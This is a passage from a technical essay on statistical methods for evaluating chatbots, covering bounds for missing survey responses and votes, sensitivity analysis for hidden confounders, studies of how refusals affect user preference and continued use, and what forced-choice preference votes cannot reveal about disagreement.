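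Suppose 60% of users respond in arm A, where 57% of respondents are satisfied, and 50% respond in arm B, where 55% are satisfied. The observed difference is 2 points in favour of A. The worst-case bounds for satisfaction among all users are 34.2% to 74.2% in arm A and 27.5% to 77.5% in arm B, so the difference between the arms could be anything from −43.3 to +46.7 points.

Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, obtained much narrower bounds by asking about a smaller group: the people who would respond in either arm. The method requires random assignment and a monotonicity assumption about responses. In this example, anyone who would respond in arm B must also respond in arm A. The calculation then has three steps:

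1. Out of every 100 users in arm A, 60 respond. Since 50 in 100 respond in arm B, 50 of these 60 would respond in either arm, and the other 10 respond only because they got A.
2. We don't know which 10 these are. Of the 60 respondents, 34.2 are satisfied and 25.8 are not. If the 10 are all satisfied, the remaining 50 include 24.2 satisfied users, or 48.4%. If the 10 are all dissatisfied, the remaining 50 include 34.2 satisfied users, or 68.4%.
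3. All respondents in arm B would respond in either arm, so their 55% needs no correction. Subtracting it gives a difference between −6.6 and +13.4 points.

The trimmed share of arm A's respondents is (60 − 50) / 60, or one sixth. Unless trimming removes all the satisfied or all the dissatisfied respondents, the width of the range is the gap in response rates divided by the lower rate, here 10 / 50, or 20 points. A low response rate therefore doesn't widen the range if it is equal in both arms and monotonicity holds, although the result then describes only the few people who respond. In the simulation with response rates of 15% and 9%, the width could reach 67 points.

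Lee developed the method to study whether Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised wages. Wages are observed only for people with jobs. Four years after random assignment, 61% of the programme group and 57% of the control group had a recorded wage. Worst-case bounds put the effect on log wages between −0.75 and 0.80. Trimming 6.8% of the programme group's recorded wages narrowed this to between −0.019 and 0.093, one fourteenth of the original width.

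Facts about users recorded before assignment can narrow the bounds further. Suppose satisfaction in arm A is 90% among programmers and 24% among casual users, the groups are the same size, and both have the response rates above. Out of every 100 programmers in arm A, 60 respond and only 6 of them are dissatisfied, so the analyst can't trim 10 dissatisfied ones. Trimming within each group gives an overall difference between −6.6 and +9.4 points. With yes-or-no answers, dividing users into groups helps only if some group is nearly unanimous.

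### How monotonicity can fail

Monotonicity must hold for every person, not just on average. Suppose assistant A pleases some users so much that they answer the survey, while its long replies drive away others who would have answered under B. A's response rate may still be higher overall, but monotonicity fails because some people who would respond under B would not respond under A.

If even 5% of users respond only in arm B, violating monotonicity, then 45% respond whichever arm they are in and 15% respond only in arm A. The analyst now has to trim both arms, and the range widens from 20 points to 44 (−18.4 to +26.0). Lee notes that bounds without monotonicity can be informative only when the two response rates add up to more than 100%. Here they add up to 110%, but the bounds are still uninformative if there is no limit on the share of users who violate monotonicity. As few as 10% of users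 might then respond whichever arm they are in, and these could all be satisfied with one assistant and dissatisfied with the other, so the difference could be anything from −100 to +100 points.

*Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* (2025) shows that experiments have limited power to detect violations of monotonicity in practice. Lee suggests comparing the background characteristics of respondents in the two arms when response rates are equal. A difference is evidence against monotonicity, but similar characteristics don't confirm it, because people who respond only in one arm may resemble those who respond only in the other. The assumption therefore has to be justified by how people decide whether to respond, as *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) argues. Monotonicity would be fairly convincing if the arms differed only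 in how prominently they displayed the survey, and much less so if they differed in the assistant's behaviour.

Semenova (2020), in *Generalized Lee Bounds*, found that monotonicity fails in the Job Corps data. Her version allows the programme to raise employment in some groups and lower it in others, as long as background characteristics identify the direction for each group. With this weaker assumption, she still estimated a positive wage effect of 4.0% to 4.6% in week 90, slightly below the 4.9% she got with Lee's approach. For chatbot surveys, an analyst could let the direction differ between, say, new and experienced users. But *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) points out that the assumption may still be too strong, because the direction must be the same for every person within a group.

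*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on working with AI, illustrates both outcomes. On one task, the treatment made participants less likely to produce a document. The estimated effect on the outcome score was −4.96, and trimming gave a range from −7.01 to −3.34, so it remained negative. On another task, the estimate was +0.77, but the range ran from −1.58 to +1.90, which includes zero. According to the paper, monotonicity is also less clear-cut for the second task, so even that range may be too narrow.

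### Adding sampling error

The calculations so far treat the recorded percentages as exact. But both ends of the range are estimates, so a confidence interval has to extend beyond them. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, showed how far it should extend for a mean with missing values, such as a win rate with missing votes.

An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction and allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. When the range is wide, the true win rate can't be close to both ends at once. If it is near the lower end, there is almost no chance that the estimated upper end falls below it. The whole 5% can therefore go to one side, which reduces the multiplier to 1.645. With L and U as the estimated bounds, the interval is

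[L − C × SE(L), U + C × SE(U)],

where SE is the standard error of each bound and C solves

Φ(C + (U − L) / max(SE(L), SE(U))) − Φ(−C) = 0.95.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. C is 1.96 when the bounds coincide and falls to 1.68 when the bounds are only one standard error apart. Always using 1.645 would be a mistake because the interval's coverage could fall to 90% when almost no votes are missing.

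For the worst-case range of 34.2% to 74.2%, the standard errors are under half a point and the interval is 33.4% to 74.9%, so sampling error adds very little to the uncertainty from the missing votes. For the narrower range of 50.2% to 58.2%, the interval is 49.6% to 58.8%, so 10,000 comparisons don't establish A's majority even if the limit on non-voters is correct. With the same percentages, about 100,000 comparisons would establish it.

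In *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, Stoye (2007) found that Imbens and Manski's more general result relies on a hidden assumption that the estimate of the range's width becomes extremely precise as the width approaches zero. This assumption may not hold for every kind of bound, but it holds for missing votes because the width is the missing share, and a share close to zero varies little between samples.

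The interval covers the true win rate with 95% probability, not the entire identified set. Covering the whole set generally requires the larger multiplier of 1.96. *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) gives Imbens and Manski's formula but describes the result as an interval that contains the whole set.

The difference can affect decisions. *Set Coverage and Robust Policy* (Henry and Onatski, 2021) gives the example of a planner who can offer education to women, men or everyone, but can't tell from the data whether the talented people are all women or all men. A method that includes each possibility 95% of the time may leave one out up to 10% of the time. The planner would then confidently favour one sex, and might choose the wrong one. A developer who uses a worst-case rule should therefore cover the whole set. Rankings also need wider intervals because they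 involve several ranges at once. *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) extends the approach to entire curves, such as a win rate that varies with prompt length.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

The objection that worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful is older than the modern theory. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case analysis of survey non-response in 1954, but by 1977 Cochran considered the resulting error values too large to be useful. Manski replies that when credible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept that they can't draw the conclusion they wanted. Wide bounds also give people who disagree about the assumptions a common starting point.

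Manski's reply seems right, because reporting a single number doesn't remove the uncertainty. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) obtains single numbers for ranking models by assuming that votes are missing at random. According to the paper, if this assumption fails, no method can guarantee an unbiased estimate without more assumptions or information. In the main example, missing at random means that exactly 57% of non-voters prefer A. An analyst who rejects the bounds of 34.2% to 74.2% as too wide has to explain why 57% is a more credible figure for non-voters than 50% or 45%.

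An analysis doesn't have to end with a wide range. The range shows how much a narrower answer would depend on assumptions about the missing votes, and the breakdown value of 39.5% makes a vague worry about silent users specific enough to debate. Worst-case bounds can even settle a question on their own, as they did for programmers in the example.

Narrower bounds may describe a less useful quantity. Manski criticises economists for replacing the effect they care about with one they can estimate precisely for a special subgroup. The same criticism applies to Lee's bounds when a developer has to choose one assistant for everyone. In the example, these bounds describe only the 50% of users who would respond in either arm. The other users may include those most put off by the assistant.

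The objection is strongest when hardly anyone responds. In the study of Google's coding assistant, developers rated only 0.6% of conversation turns, so the worst-case range for the share of turns they liked is 99.4 percentage points wide. Limits on voting rates or on non-voters' tastes would determine almost the entire answer, and following up with a random sample of silent users would be more informative than refining the bounds.

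## Measuring how strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Even if everyone votes, a hidden confounder can distort a win rate. Suppose half of assistant A's answers contain a bulleted list, and A wins 60% of comparisons when its answer has a list and 50% when it doesn't. The lists may have raised the win rate by 10 points, but an unrecorded factor, such as wanting a quick overview, may lead users both to write prompts that elicit lists and to like A's answers for other reasons.

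A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong the unrecorded factor would have to be to account for all 10 points. Researchers measure that strength in several units, which are not interchangeable.

### Γ and matched pairs

Rosenbaum's sensitivity parameter Γ applies to matched pairs. Here, a pair consists of two comparisons with nearly the same prompt and the same recorded facts, where A's answer has a list in only one of them. Let π₁ and π₂ be the true probabilities of a list in the two comparisons, including the influence of unrecorded factors. Γ limits the ratio of their odds:

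1/Γ ≤ [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₂/(1 − π₂)] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, the two comparisons were equally likely to get the list. If Γ is 2, one may have had twice the odds of the other.

Only discordant pairs, in which A won one comparison and lost the other, help to test for an effect. Suppose there are 200 of them, and A won with the list in 130. If lists have no effect, A would have won the same comparison wherever the list appeared. The probability that the list appeared in that comparison is 50% without a hidden confounder and at most Γ/(1 + Γ) with one. The largest possible p-value is therefore the probability that a binomial variable with 200 trials and success probability Γ/(1 + Γ) is at least 130.

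| Γ | Highest chance that the list is in the comparison A won | Expected number of such pairs | Largest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 100 | below 0.0001 |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | 109 | 0.002 |
| 1.44 | 59.0% | 118 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 133 | 0.72 |

The result stays significant at the 5% level up to a Γ of about 1.44. A hidden factor that raised the odds of a list by 50% could explain the result.

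This breakdown value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. With 2,000 discordant pairs and the same 65% split, it would be about 1.72, and no number of pairs could raise it above 130/70, or 1.86. A value near 1 may therefore just mean that there were few pairs. The calculation also takes the worst case for votes, because it allows the hidden factor to determine almost perfectly which comparisons A wins. A factor that doubles the odds of a list but barely affects votes would have little effect on the result.

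### Λ and the range of possible effects

The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, gives a range for the effect itself. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use it to choose policies that hold up when a hidden confounder may be present. Let e(x) be the propensity for a list given the recorded facts x, and e(x, u) the propensity given an unrecorded factor u as well. The model assumes that

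1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u)/(1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x)/(1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ.

To find the effect of lists, we need A's win rate if every answer had a list. Half of the answers do, and A wins 60% of those comparisons. Let q₁ be the share of the other half that A would have won with a list. That win rate is then 0.3 + 0.5q₁.

Λ restricts q₁ because any kind of comparison can be at most Λ times as common, and at least 1/Λ times as common, among answers without lists as among answers with them. The share that A would win with a list must therefore lie between 0.6/Λ and 0.6Λ, and the share it would lose between 0.4/Λ and 0.4Λ. Since the two shares add up to 1,

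max(0.6/Λ, 1 − 0.4Λ) ≤ q₁ ≤ min(0.6Λ, 1 − 0.4/Λ).

At Λ = 2, q₁ is between 30% and 80%, so A's win rate with lists everywhere is between 45% and 70%. The same calculation for answers without lists, starting from 50%, gives a win rate between 37.5% and 62.5%. The effect of lists is therefore between 45 − 62.5 = −17.5 points and 70 − 37.5 = +32.5 points.

| Λ | Sharp bounds on the effect | Bounds from simple reweighting |
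|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +10 |
| 1.25 | 0 to +19.0 | −1.0 to +20.8 |
| 1.5 | −8.3 to +25.0 | −10.0 to +29.2 |
| 2 | −17.5 to +32.5 | −23.8 to +41.7 |
| No limit | −45 to +55 | |

At Λ = 1.25, hidden confounding could account for the entire 10-point estimate. In one possible population, A would win 55% of comparisons with or without a list and lose the other 45% either way. Lists appear in 54.5% of the comparisons A wins (odds of 1.2) and 44.4% of those it loses (odds of 0.8). So A wins 60% of comparisons with lists and 50% of those without, as in the recorded data, even though lists have no effect.

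Both odds are within a factor of 1.25 of the overall odds of 1, but they differ from each other by a factor of 1.5, so the same population has a Γ of 1.5. In general, Γ can be as large as Λ², because Γ compares two cases with each other, while Λ compares each case with the average.

The last column of the table shows the results when the analyst ignores part of the information. Estimates of this kind weight each comparison with a list by 1/e(x, u), so that the weighted comparisons represent all comparisons. At Λ = 2 each weight must be between 1.5 and 3. Under simple reweighting, A's win rate is the weight of its wins divided by the total weight. This rate is highest, at 75%, when each win has a weight of 3 and each loss has a weight of 1.5.

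However, the comparisons with lists are half of the total, so their weights must average exactly 2, and these average 2.4. Rescaling them to average 2 gives 2.5 for wins and 1.25 for losses, but the weight for losses is then below the permitted minimum. The sharp solution keeps losses at 1.5 and gives wins 2.33, for a win rate of 70%. Jin, Xu and colleagues criticise an earlier reweighting method for learning policies because its loose bounds make the chosen policies too cautious.

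### Limiting average confounding

Λ has to cover the worst case, so a few unusual comparisons can determine it. Suppose a hidden instruction raised the odds of a list tenfold in 1% of the comparisons with lists, and hidden factors had almost no influence on the rest. Λ would have to be 10, and the bounds would run from −39.5 to +50.5 points, nearly as wide as with no limit. Yet a factor this rare would change A's estimated win rate with lists by less than half a point.

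In the supplement to *Sensitivity Analysis under the f-Sensitivity Models*, Jin, Ren and Zhou limit an average instead. For each comparison with a list, they divide the odds of a list given the recorded facts by the odds given those facts and the hidden factor. They apply a function f to this ratio and require the average result to be at most ρ. With f(z) = (z − 1)², one of their choices, ρ is 0.008 for the rare instruction and 0.042 for the population in which lists have no effect. This ordering makes more sense than the one from Λ, under which the rare instruction is far stronger. But few people have any intuition about whether 0.04 is a lot.

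Another approach lets some cases break the limit. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) allows confounding to vary in strength and propensities to be 0 or 1 for a share of cases, which would suit a chatbot that always refuses certain requests. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) connects its model to one that limits the proportion of cases with any hidden confounding. The choice between these versions depends on whether the analyst expects confounding to influence many users weakly or a few strongly. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) uses a general framework that includes the Γ, Λ and f-sensitivity models as special cases.

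### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value measures a confounder by the variation it explains. It applies to estimates from linear regression. Let R² be the share of the variation in votes that lists explain after accounting for recorded facts, and let f² = R²/(1 − R²). The robustness value RV solves RV²/(1 − RV) = f², so

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

In the example, lists explain 1.01% of the variation in votes, so f² is 0.0102 and RV is 9.6%. A hidden factor could reduce the estimate to zero if it explained 9.6% of the remaining variation in both lists and votes, but not if it explained less than 9.6% of each.

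If half of users had an unrecorded trait, it would have to change both the frequency of lists and A's win rate by about 31 points to account for the 10 points at issue. The bias is roughly the product of these two differences, and 0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.10.

A hidden factor that explains less than 9.6% of the variation in either lists or votes can still account for the estimate if it explains enough of the variation in the other. In the population where lists have no effect, the factor explains only 1% of the variation in lists but all of the variation in votes. Λ puts no limit on how strongly the factor affects votes, so its bounds allow for the most harmful case. This is why the same estimate looks fragile at Λ = 1.25 and fairly solid at RV = 9.6%.

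### The E-value and refusals in Chatbot Arena

The E-value uses risk ratios, which compare the probability of an outcome in two groups. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

The formula follows from a limit on the bias that a confounder can cause. If the confounder has a risk ratio of a with the exposure and b with the outcome, it can inflate the observed ratio by a factor of at most ab/(a + b − 1). E is the value of a and b, when the two are equal, that makes this limit equal to the observed ratio. For observed ratios below 1, the analyst first takes the reciprocal.

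*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyses 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. A classifier labelled each response as normal, an ethical refusal, a technical refusal or an answer with a disclaimer. Normal responses won 36% of their comparisons, lost 33% and tied 31%. Ethical refusals won 8%, lost 51% and tied 41%.

The risk ratio for winning is 36/8, or 4.5, and the E-value is 4.5 + √(4.5 × 3.5) ≈ 8.5. To explain the whole gap, a hidden factor would have to make winning 8.5 times as likely and be 8.5 times as common among normal responses as among ethical refusals. If one of these ratios were smaller, the other would have to be larger, and neither could be below 4.5.

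But the same votes give a much lower E-value if the outcome is losing. The risk ratio is then 51/33, or 1.55, and its E-value is about 2.5. Both outcomes are valid choices. A ratio is large when the baseline probability is small, so an E-value of 8.5 partly reflects how rarely refusals win.

The E-value also contains no information about whether a suitable confounder exists. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked language models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They found that the order of the names affected the answers, with an E-value of 3.28 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, but they asked about every pair in both orders, which already prevents most confounding of order. The E-values were only about 1.1 to 1.6 for the influence of an entity's popularity, where hidden confounders are a more realistic concern.

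In the Arena case, the structure of the data is more reassuring than the E-value. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt from the same user, so the user's mood or the prompt's topic can't easily explain why the refusing response loses 51% of the time and wins 8%. Those factors might still affect how often votes are ties, or how much refusals annoy people. To explain the gap between losses and wins, a confounder would have to differ between the two responses, as model quality would if weaker models refused more often.

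Pasch partly addresses this with a regression that controls for the two models being compared, response length and the responses' similarity to the prompt. Ethical refusals still lower the win rate by 37.5 points, with a standard error of 1.1. That adjusted figure doesn't yield a sensible E-value, because subtracting 37.5 points from a win rate of 36% gives a negative number.

### RAW: refusals and continued use

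A vote shows which answer a user preferred, but not whether the user kept using the chatbot. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how refusals affect whether users continue, using 354,127 conversations with 15 deployed models from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Kireyev calls one model in one pool of conversations a cell. There are 19 cells because four of the models appear in two pools each.

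The design relies on the randomness in how chatbots generate text. One request for a cartoon episode appears word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4-Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once. If chance alone determines which conversations get a refusal, comparing such conversations shows the effect of refusing.

Kireyev estimates the average effect of a refusal in the model's first reply on whether the user sends another message, among conversations where the model did refuse. The analysis is restricted to prompts with at least a slight moderation risk, and it adjusts for a risk score and a numerical representation of the prompt's text. The main estimator is doubly robust and combines a model of refusals with a model of continuation. Three other estimators, two of which use matched pairs, serve as checks.

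Thirteen cells had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, refusals reduced continuation by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Adjustment changed the estimate a lot in some cells. For Koala-13b, users continued 21 points less often after refusals, but the adjusted effect was only 3 points, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply.

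The effect also depended on the users. For the same version of GPT-4o, it was −7.6 points in general traffic and −2.9 in a pool of risky prompts. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, often so predictably that there were too few comparable answers, and it was not included in the main panel.

Continued use is an imperfect sign of satisfaction. Of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal, 78% repeated the request or tried to get around the refusal. The estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo was even positive, at 8.2 points, with an interval from −5.9 to +22.2. For that model, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, which prompted it to try again. Conversely, someone who pastes the same prompt into a new conversation counts as having left the old one.

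Kireyev's appendix reports the Γ at which each matched estimate would lose significance at the 5% level. Kireyev treats a Γ of 3 or more as strong, and six cells in the main panel meet that threshold.

| Cell | Pairs matched on | Matched estimate | Main estimate (95% interval) | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), risky prompts | Risk score and text | −30.6 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | 6.34 |
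| GPT-4o-mini, general traffic | Risk score only | −13.1 | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) | 4.94 |
| Vicuna-33b | Risk score only | −32.8 | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | 4.22 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023), risky prompts | Risk score and text | −11.9 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | 3.31 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | Risk score and text | −8.0 | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | 3.21 |
| Koala-13b | Risk score only | −16.0 | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) | 3.13 |

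These values are less reassuring than they look. Each Γ was calculated for the matched estimate, not the main one, and for GPT-4o-mini and Koala-13b the main estimate is indistinguishable from zero. Prompts matched only on a risk score can also be very different. One pair in the study matched a request for code to destroy the world with a medical exam question about a facial nerve. The odds of refusal for such prompts could easily differ by more than a factor of five.

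For GPT-4o-mini, the prompt text is a confounder that score matching does not adjust for. Adjusting for it shrinks the estimate from −13.1 to about −1, even though the original estimate had a Γ of 4.94. A Γ threshold of 3 is therefore too low for poorly matched pairs.

The three values from pairs with similar text are better evidence, but they may still be too high because the test treats pairs as independent, while many conversations come from the same users. For GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023), allowing for repeated users made the interval around the main estimate about five times as wide.

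### When the label is wrong

A language model labelled which replies in RAW were refusals, so some labels must be wrong. Random mistakes would only push the estimates towards zero. Mistakes related to whether users continue are more serious, and Kireyev calculated how common they would have to be to reverse each result.

The published figures for GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) imply that about 14.1% of users continued after a labelled refusal, compared with 27.5% expected without one. Some of those labelled refusals may really have been partial answers, and in the worst case every user who received a mislabelled answer left. If m = 14.1% and ε is the share of refusal labels that are wrong, users then continued after m/(1 − ε) of the true refusals. This equals the expected 27.5% when ε = 1 − 14.1/27.5, or about 49%. A second classifier, WildGuard, disagreed with only 6.4% of these refusal labels.

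Across the seven cells with a significant effect, these thresholds ranged from 24% to 51%, all at least twice the observed disagreement. Kireyev also changed the labels in two cells and repeated the whole analysis. The sign flipped at a lower percentage than the formula predicted. In one cell it flipped at 17.6% instead of 31.5%, which is still about four times the observed disagreement there.

The margin for the opposite error is smaller. If some replies labelled as answers were really refusals, and all of those users continued, an error rate of 3.1% would be enough to cancel the GPT-4o effect on risky prompts. WildGuard disagreed with 2.4% of the labels.

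The rate at which the classifiers disagree also does not measure their error rate, because both can make the same mistake. As a further check, Kireyev repeated the analysis with WildGuard's labels alone. All seven effects stayed negative and six remained significant, though the significance tests did not account for repeated users. The effect for Vicuna-13b shrank from −7.1 to −1.8 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

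### Calibrating against recorded facts

Whether Λ = 1.25 is large depends on which hidden confounders are plausible. Jin, Ren and Zhou note that nobody can estimate the strength of hidden confounding without additional information. The usual substitute is to pretend that a recorded variable is missing and measure how much that matters.

Suppose programming and casual chat each account for half of the comparisons, and A's answers contain lists in 60% of the programming cases and 40% of the chats. The odds of a list are then 1.5 for programming and 0.67 for chat. If the analyst leaves out the topic, the estimated odds are 1, which is off by a factor of 1.5 in both groups. If users' unrecorded objectives could matter as much as topic does, Λ should be at least 1.5. The effect of lists could then be anywhere from −8.3 to +25 points. Because that range includes zero, the finding isn't robust.

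Analysts who use shares of variance can also compare a hidden confounder with a recorded variable. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), a case study from Booking.com, uses a recorded variable of intermediate strength and concludes that the positive effect it estimates would survive comparable hidden confounding. A stronger variable might have led to a different conclusion, so the choice needs a justification.

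In *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of positive feedback online, most of the effects tested would disappear only if a hidden factor explained more than 13% of the variation. The strongest recorded factor explained 12%, so the margin is narrow if the researchers failed to record something important.

The comparison can also cast doubt on an estimate. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) found that the influence of recorded information was well above the robustness value, so a hidden factor of similar strength was plausible. But the paper adds that a factor causes much less bias when its influence on the exposure is only weakly aligned with its influence on the outcome.

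Calibration can mislead in both directions. Datasets tend to include what is easy to record, such as the time or the topic, but a user's objective may matter more than either. If the recorded variables are weak predictors, a strong hidden confounder will seem implausible by comparison.

Variables that carry overlapping information should be left out together. Dropping one of the 1,024 numbers that represent a prompt's text in RAW would change almost nothing, because the others carry much the same information, whereas dropping the whole text changed the GPT-4o-mini estimate by about 12 points.

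Experiments are a better benchmark where they exist. In a job-training application, Jin, Xu and colleagues used randomised eligibility to calculate separate bounds, then chose the smallest Λ at which the sensitivity model's lower bound was no higher than the experiment's.

A developer could randomly add or remove lists for a small group of users. If the experiment showed an effect of 4 points instead of 10, Λ would have to be at least 1.14 for the sharp bounds to include the experimental result, ignoring sampling error. The actual confounding could be stronger, because strong confounders that push in opposite directions can leave a small overall bias.

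Language models may help list candidate confounders, but analysts still need to estimate how strong each one is. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) found that all the models it tested suggested plausible unmeasured confounders for medical studies.

### Little work on reward models

Hardly any published work seems to bound a reward model under Γ or Λ. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment on users' objectives measured how confounding reduced accuracy, but it did not identify the set of rewards that a given amount of confounding allows.

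The closest research concerns the value of policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods that use records of past decisions to bound how well a different policy would have done. Some use Γ to limit the influence of a hidden confounder at every decision, and others derive sharp bounds under Λ. The calculations are most manageable when only one decision is confounded. A single vote on a pair of responses would fit that case, but these methods use recorded rewards, and preference data contain only choices.

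For one feature, votes are easy to convert into rewards. Suppose A's answers always face the same opponent and votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The recorded win rates of 60% with a list and 50% without imply that a list adds log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.5/0.5), or about 0.41, to the reward. At Λ = 2, the bounds on the two win rates allow any effect from −0.71 to +1.36. A developer who thinks that much confounding is possible can't tell whether training should encourage or discourage lists. A real reward model responds to thousands of features that occur together, and a separate limit for each would ignore the connections between them.

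Confounding can be partly avoided when studying what an existing reward model responds to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) point out in *RATE* that comparing the model's average scores for texts with and without a feature also captures the effects of whatever tends to accompany that feature. They use a language model to rewrite each response so that only the feature changes.

Rewriting also alters other things, such as typos, so the researchers rewrite the result again to reverse the change in the feature, then compare the two rewritten versions. The unwanted changes cancel out on average if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score adds to the feature's effect. The comparison shows how lists affect the reward model's score, but not whether the people whose votes trained the model liked the lists or something that came with them.

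## What forced choices leave unknown about disagreement

Suppose 60% of people who compare two responses choose A and 40% choose B. Everyone votes, nothing confounds the comparison and there are plenty of votes, so A's win rate is 60%. We still don't know why people disagreed. Perhaps 60% of them firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. Perhaps everyone leans slightly towards A and chooses it 60% of the time. Or perhaps 20% firmly prefer A and the other 80% have no preference but have to choose, so they click at random and split evenly.

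A developer would want to treat these populations differently. Two firm camps are a reason to give different users different answers. A slight shared lean toward A is a reason to average the votes and give everyone A. If most people don't care, the comparison may not be worth training on, or the question may need rewording.

### The identified set for disagreement

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly how much such a vote leaves open. In their model, a person who sees a comparison prefers A, prefers B or has no strict preference, which covers ties, refusals and responses that the person can't compare. The probabilities may differ from person to person. For person z, let a(z) be the probability of having no strict preference, and let m(z) be the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B. Three quantities then describe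 the population:

μ = average of m(z), the overall direction of preference

τ = variance of m(z) between people, the persistent disagreement

α = average of a(z), the share of responses with no strict preference

The model assumes that people without a preference choose by a fair coin. A's win rate is then (1 + μ)/2, so a win rate of 60% means that μ is 0.2. The three populations above all have this μ, but they differ in everything else:

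| Population | τ | α | Two different people disagree | One person's two answers differ | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 0.96 | 0 | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone leans slightly towards A | 0 | 0 | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 20% prefer A, 80% have no preference | 0.16 | 0.8 | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Ordinary preference data don't contain the last two columns. As Pukdee and colleagues show, comparison records encode only the probability of each choice for each pair, which here means μ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the votes are compatible with every combination of α and τ that satisfies

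0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²,

and with no others. For a win rate of 70%, μ is 0.4. The share without a preference can then be anything up to 0.6, and persistent disagreement can be anything up to 0.84 − α.

The limits on μ and τ follow because someone who has no preference 20% of the time can lean towards A or B by at most 0.8. In general, |m(z)| ≤ 1 − a(z), and averaging over people gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Since m(z) lies between −1 and 1, its square is no larger than its absolute value, so the average square is also at most 1 − α. That average equals τ + μ², so τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

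Saravanan and colleagues show that the limits are sharp by constructing a population for every point in the set. For example, when μ = 0.4 and α = 0.2, τ is 0 if every person prefers A with probability 60%, prefers B with probability 20% and otherwise has no preference. τ reaches its maximum of 0.64 if 60% of people always prefer A, 20% always prefer B and 20% never have a preference. Both populations give A 70% of the votes, and mixtures of the two produce every value of τ in between.

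Because these populations produce identical records, any test for telling two of them apart must be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however many votes it uses. The same limit applies to any rule that uses these votes to decide whether to average or personalise.

### Asking twice and letting people abstain

Asking the same person the same question twice identifies τ. Two different people can disagree because they have different preferences or because their answers are partly random, but only randomness can make one person's two answers differ. The gap between the two rates of disagreement therefore measures the persistent part:

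τ = 2 × (disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers)

At a win rate of 70%, two different people disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If the same person, asked twice, gives different answers only 10% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.10) = 0.64 and α is at most 0.84 − 0.64 = 0.2. But if people contradict themselves 42% of the time, τ is 0 and α can be anything up to 0.6, because people with a slight preference can answer as inconsistently as people with none.

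An option to abstain identifies α. Suppose 60% of people choose A, 20% choose B and 20% abstain. Then μ is 0.4 and α is 0.2, but τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.64. Only repeats and abstentions together determine all three quantities. Measuring ties separately from responses that people can't compare would require a button for each, because a single abstain button combines them.

Analysts also have to decide how to count abstentions. In this example, A's win rate is 70% if each abstention counts as half a win and 75% if the analyst drops abstentions. Both figures are valid, but the first covers all comparisons and the second covers only those where the rater made a choice.

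Both remedies need assumptions. The formula for τ requires that a person's second answer depend on the first only through that person's stable preferences. This fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose everyone chooses A with probability 70%, so τ is 0, but a quarter of people repeat their earlier answer. The same person's two answers then differ 31.5% of the time instead of 42%, and the formula gives a τ of 0.21. Putting other questions between the repeats should help. The abstain option works as intended only if people use it exactly when they have no strict preference, and not to save effort. Relaxing that assumption requires modeling when people abstain.

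A high τ doesn't prove that people have different values, because annotators who interpret "helpful" differently will also disagree persistently. If that is the cause, clearer instructions would be a better response than personalisation.

### How many repeats this takes

Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data, so the experiments check the mathematics but not how people behave. In one experiment, they created 143 populations spread across the identified set for μ = 0.4 and drew 100,000 observations for each kind of question. The ordinary votes looked essentially the same in every population.

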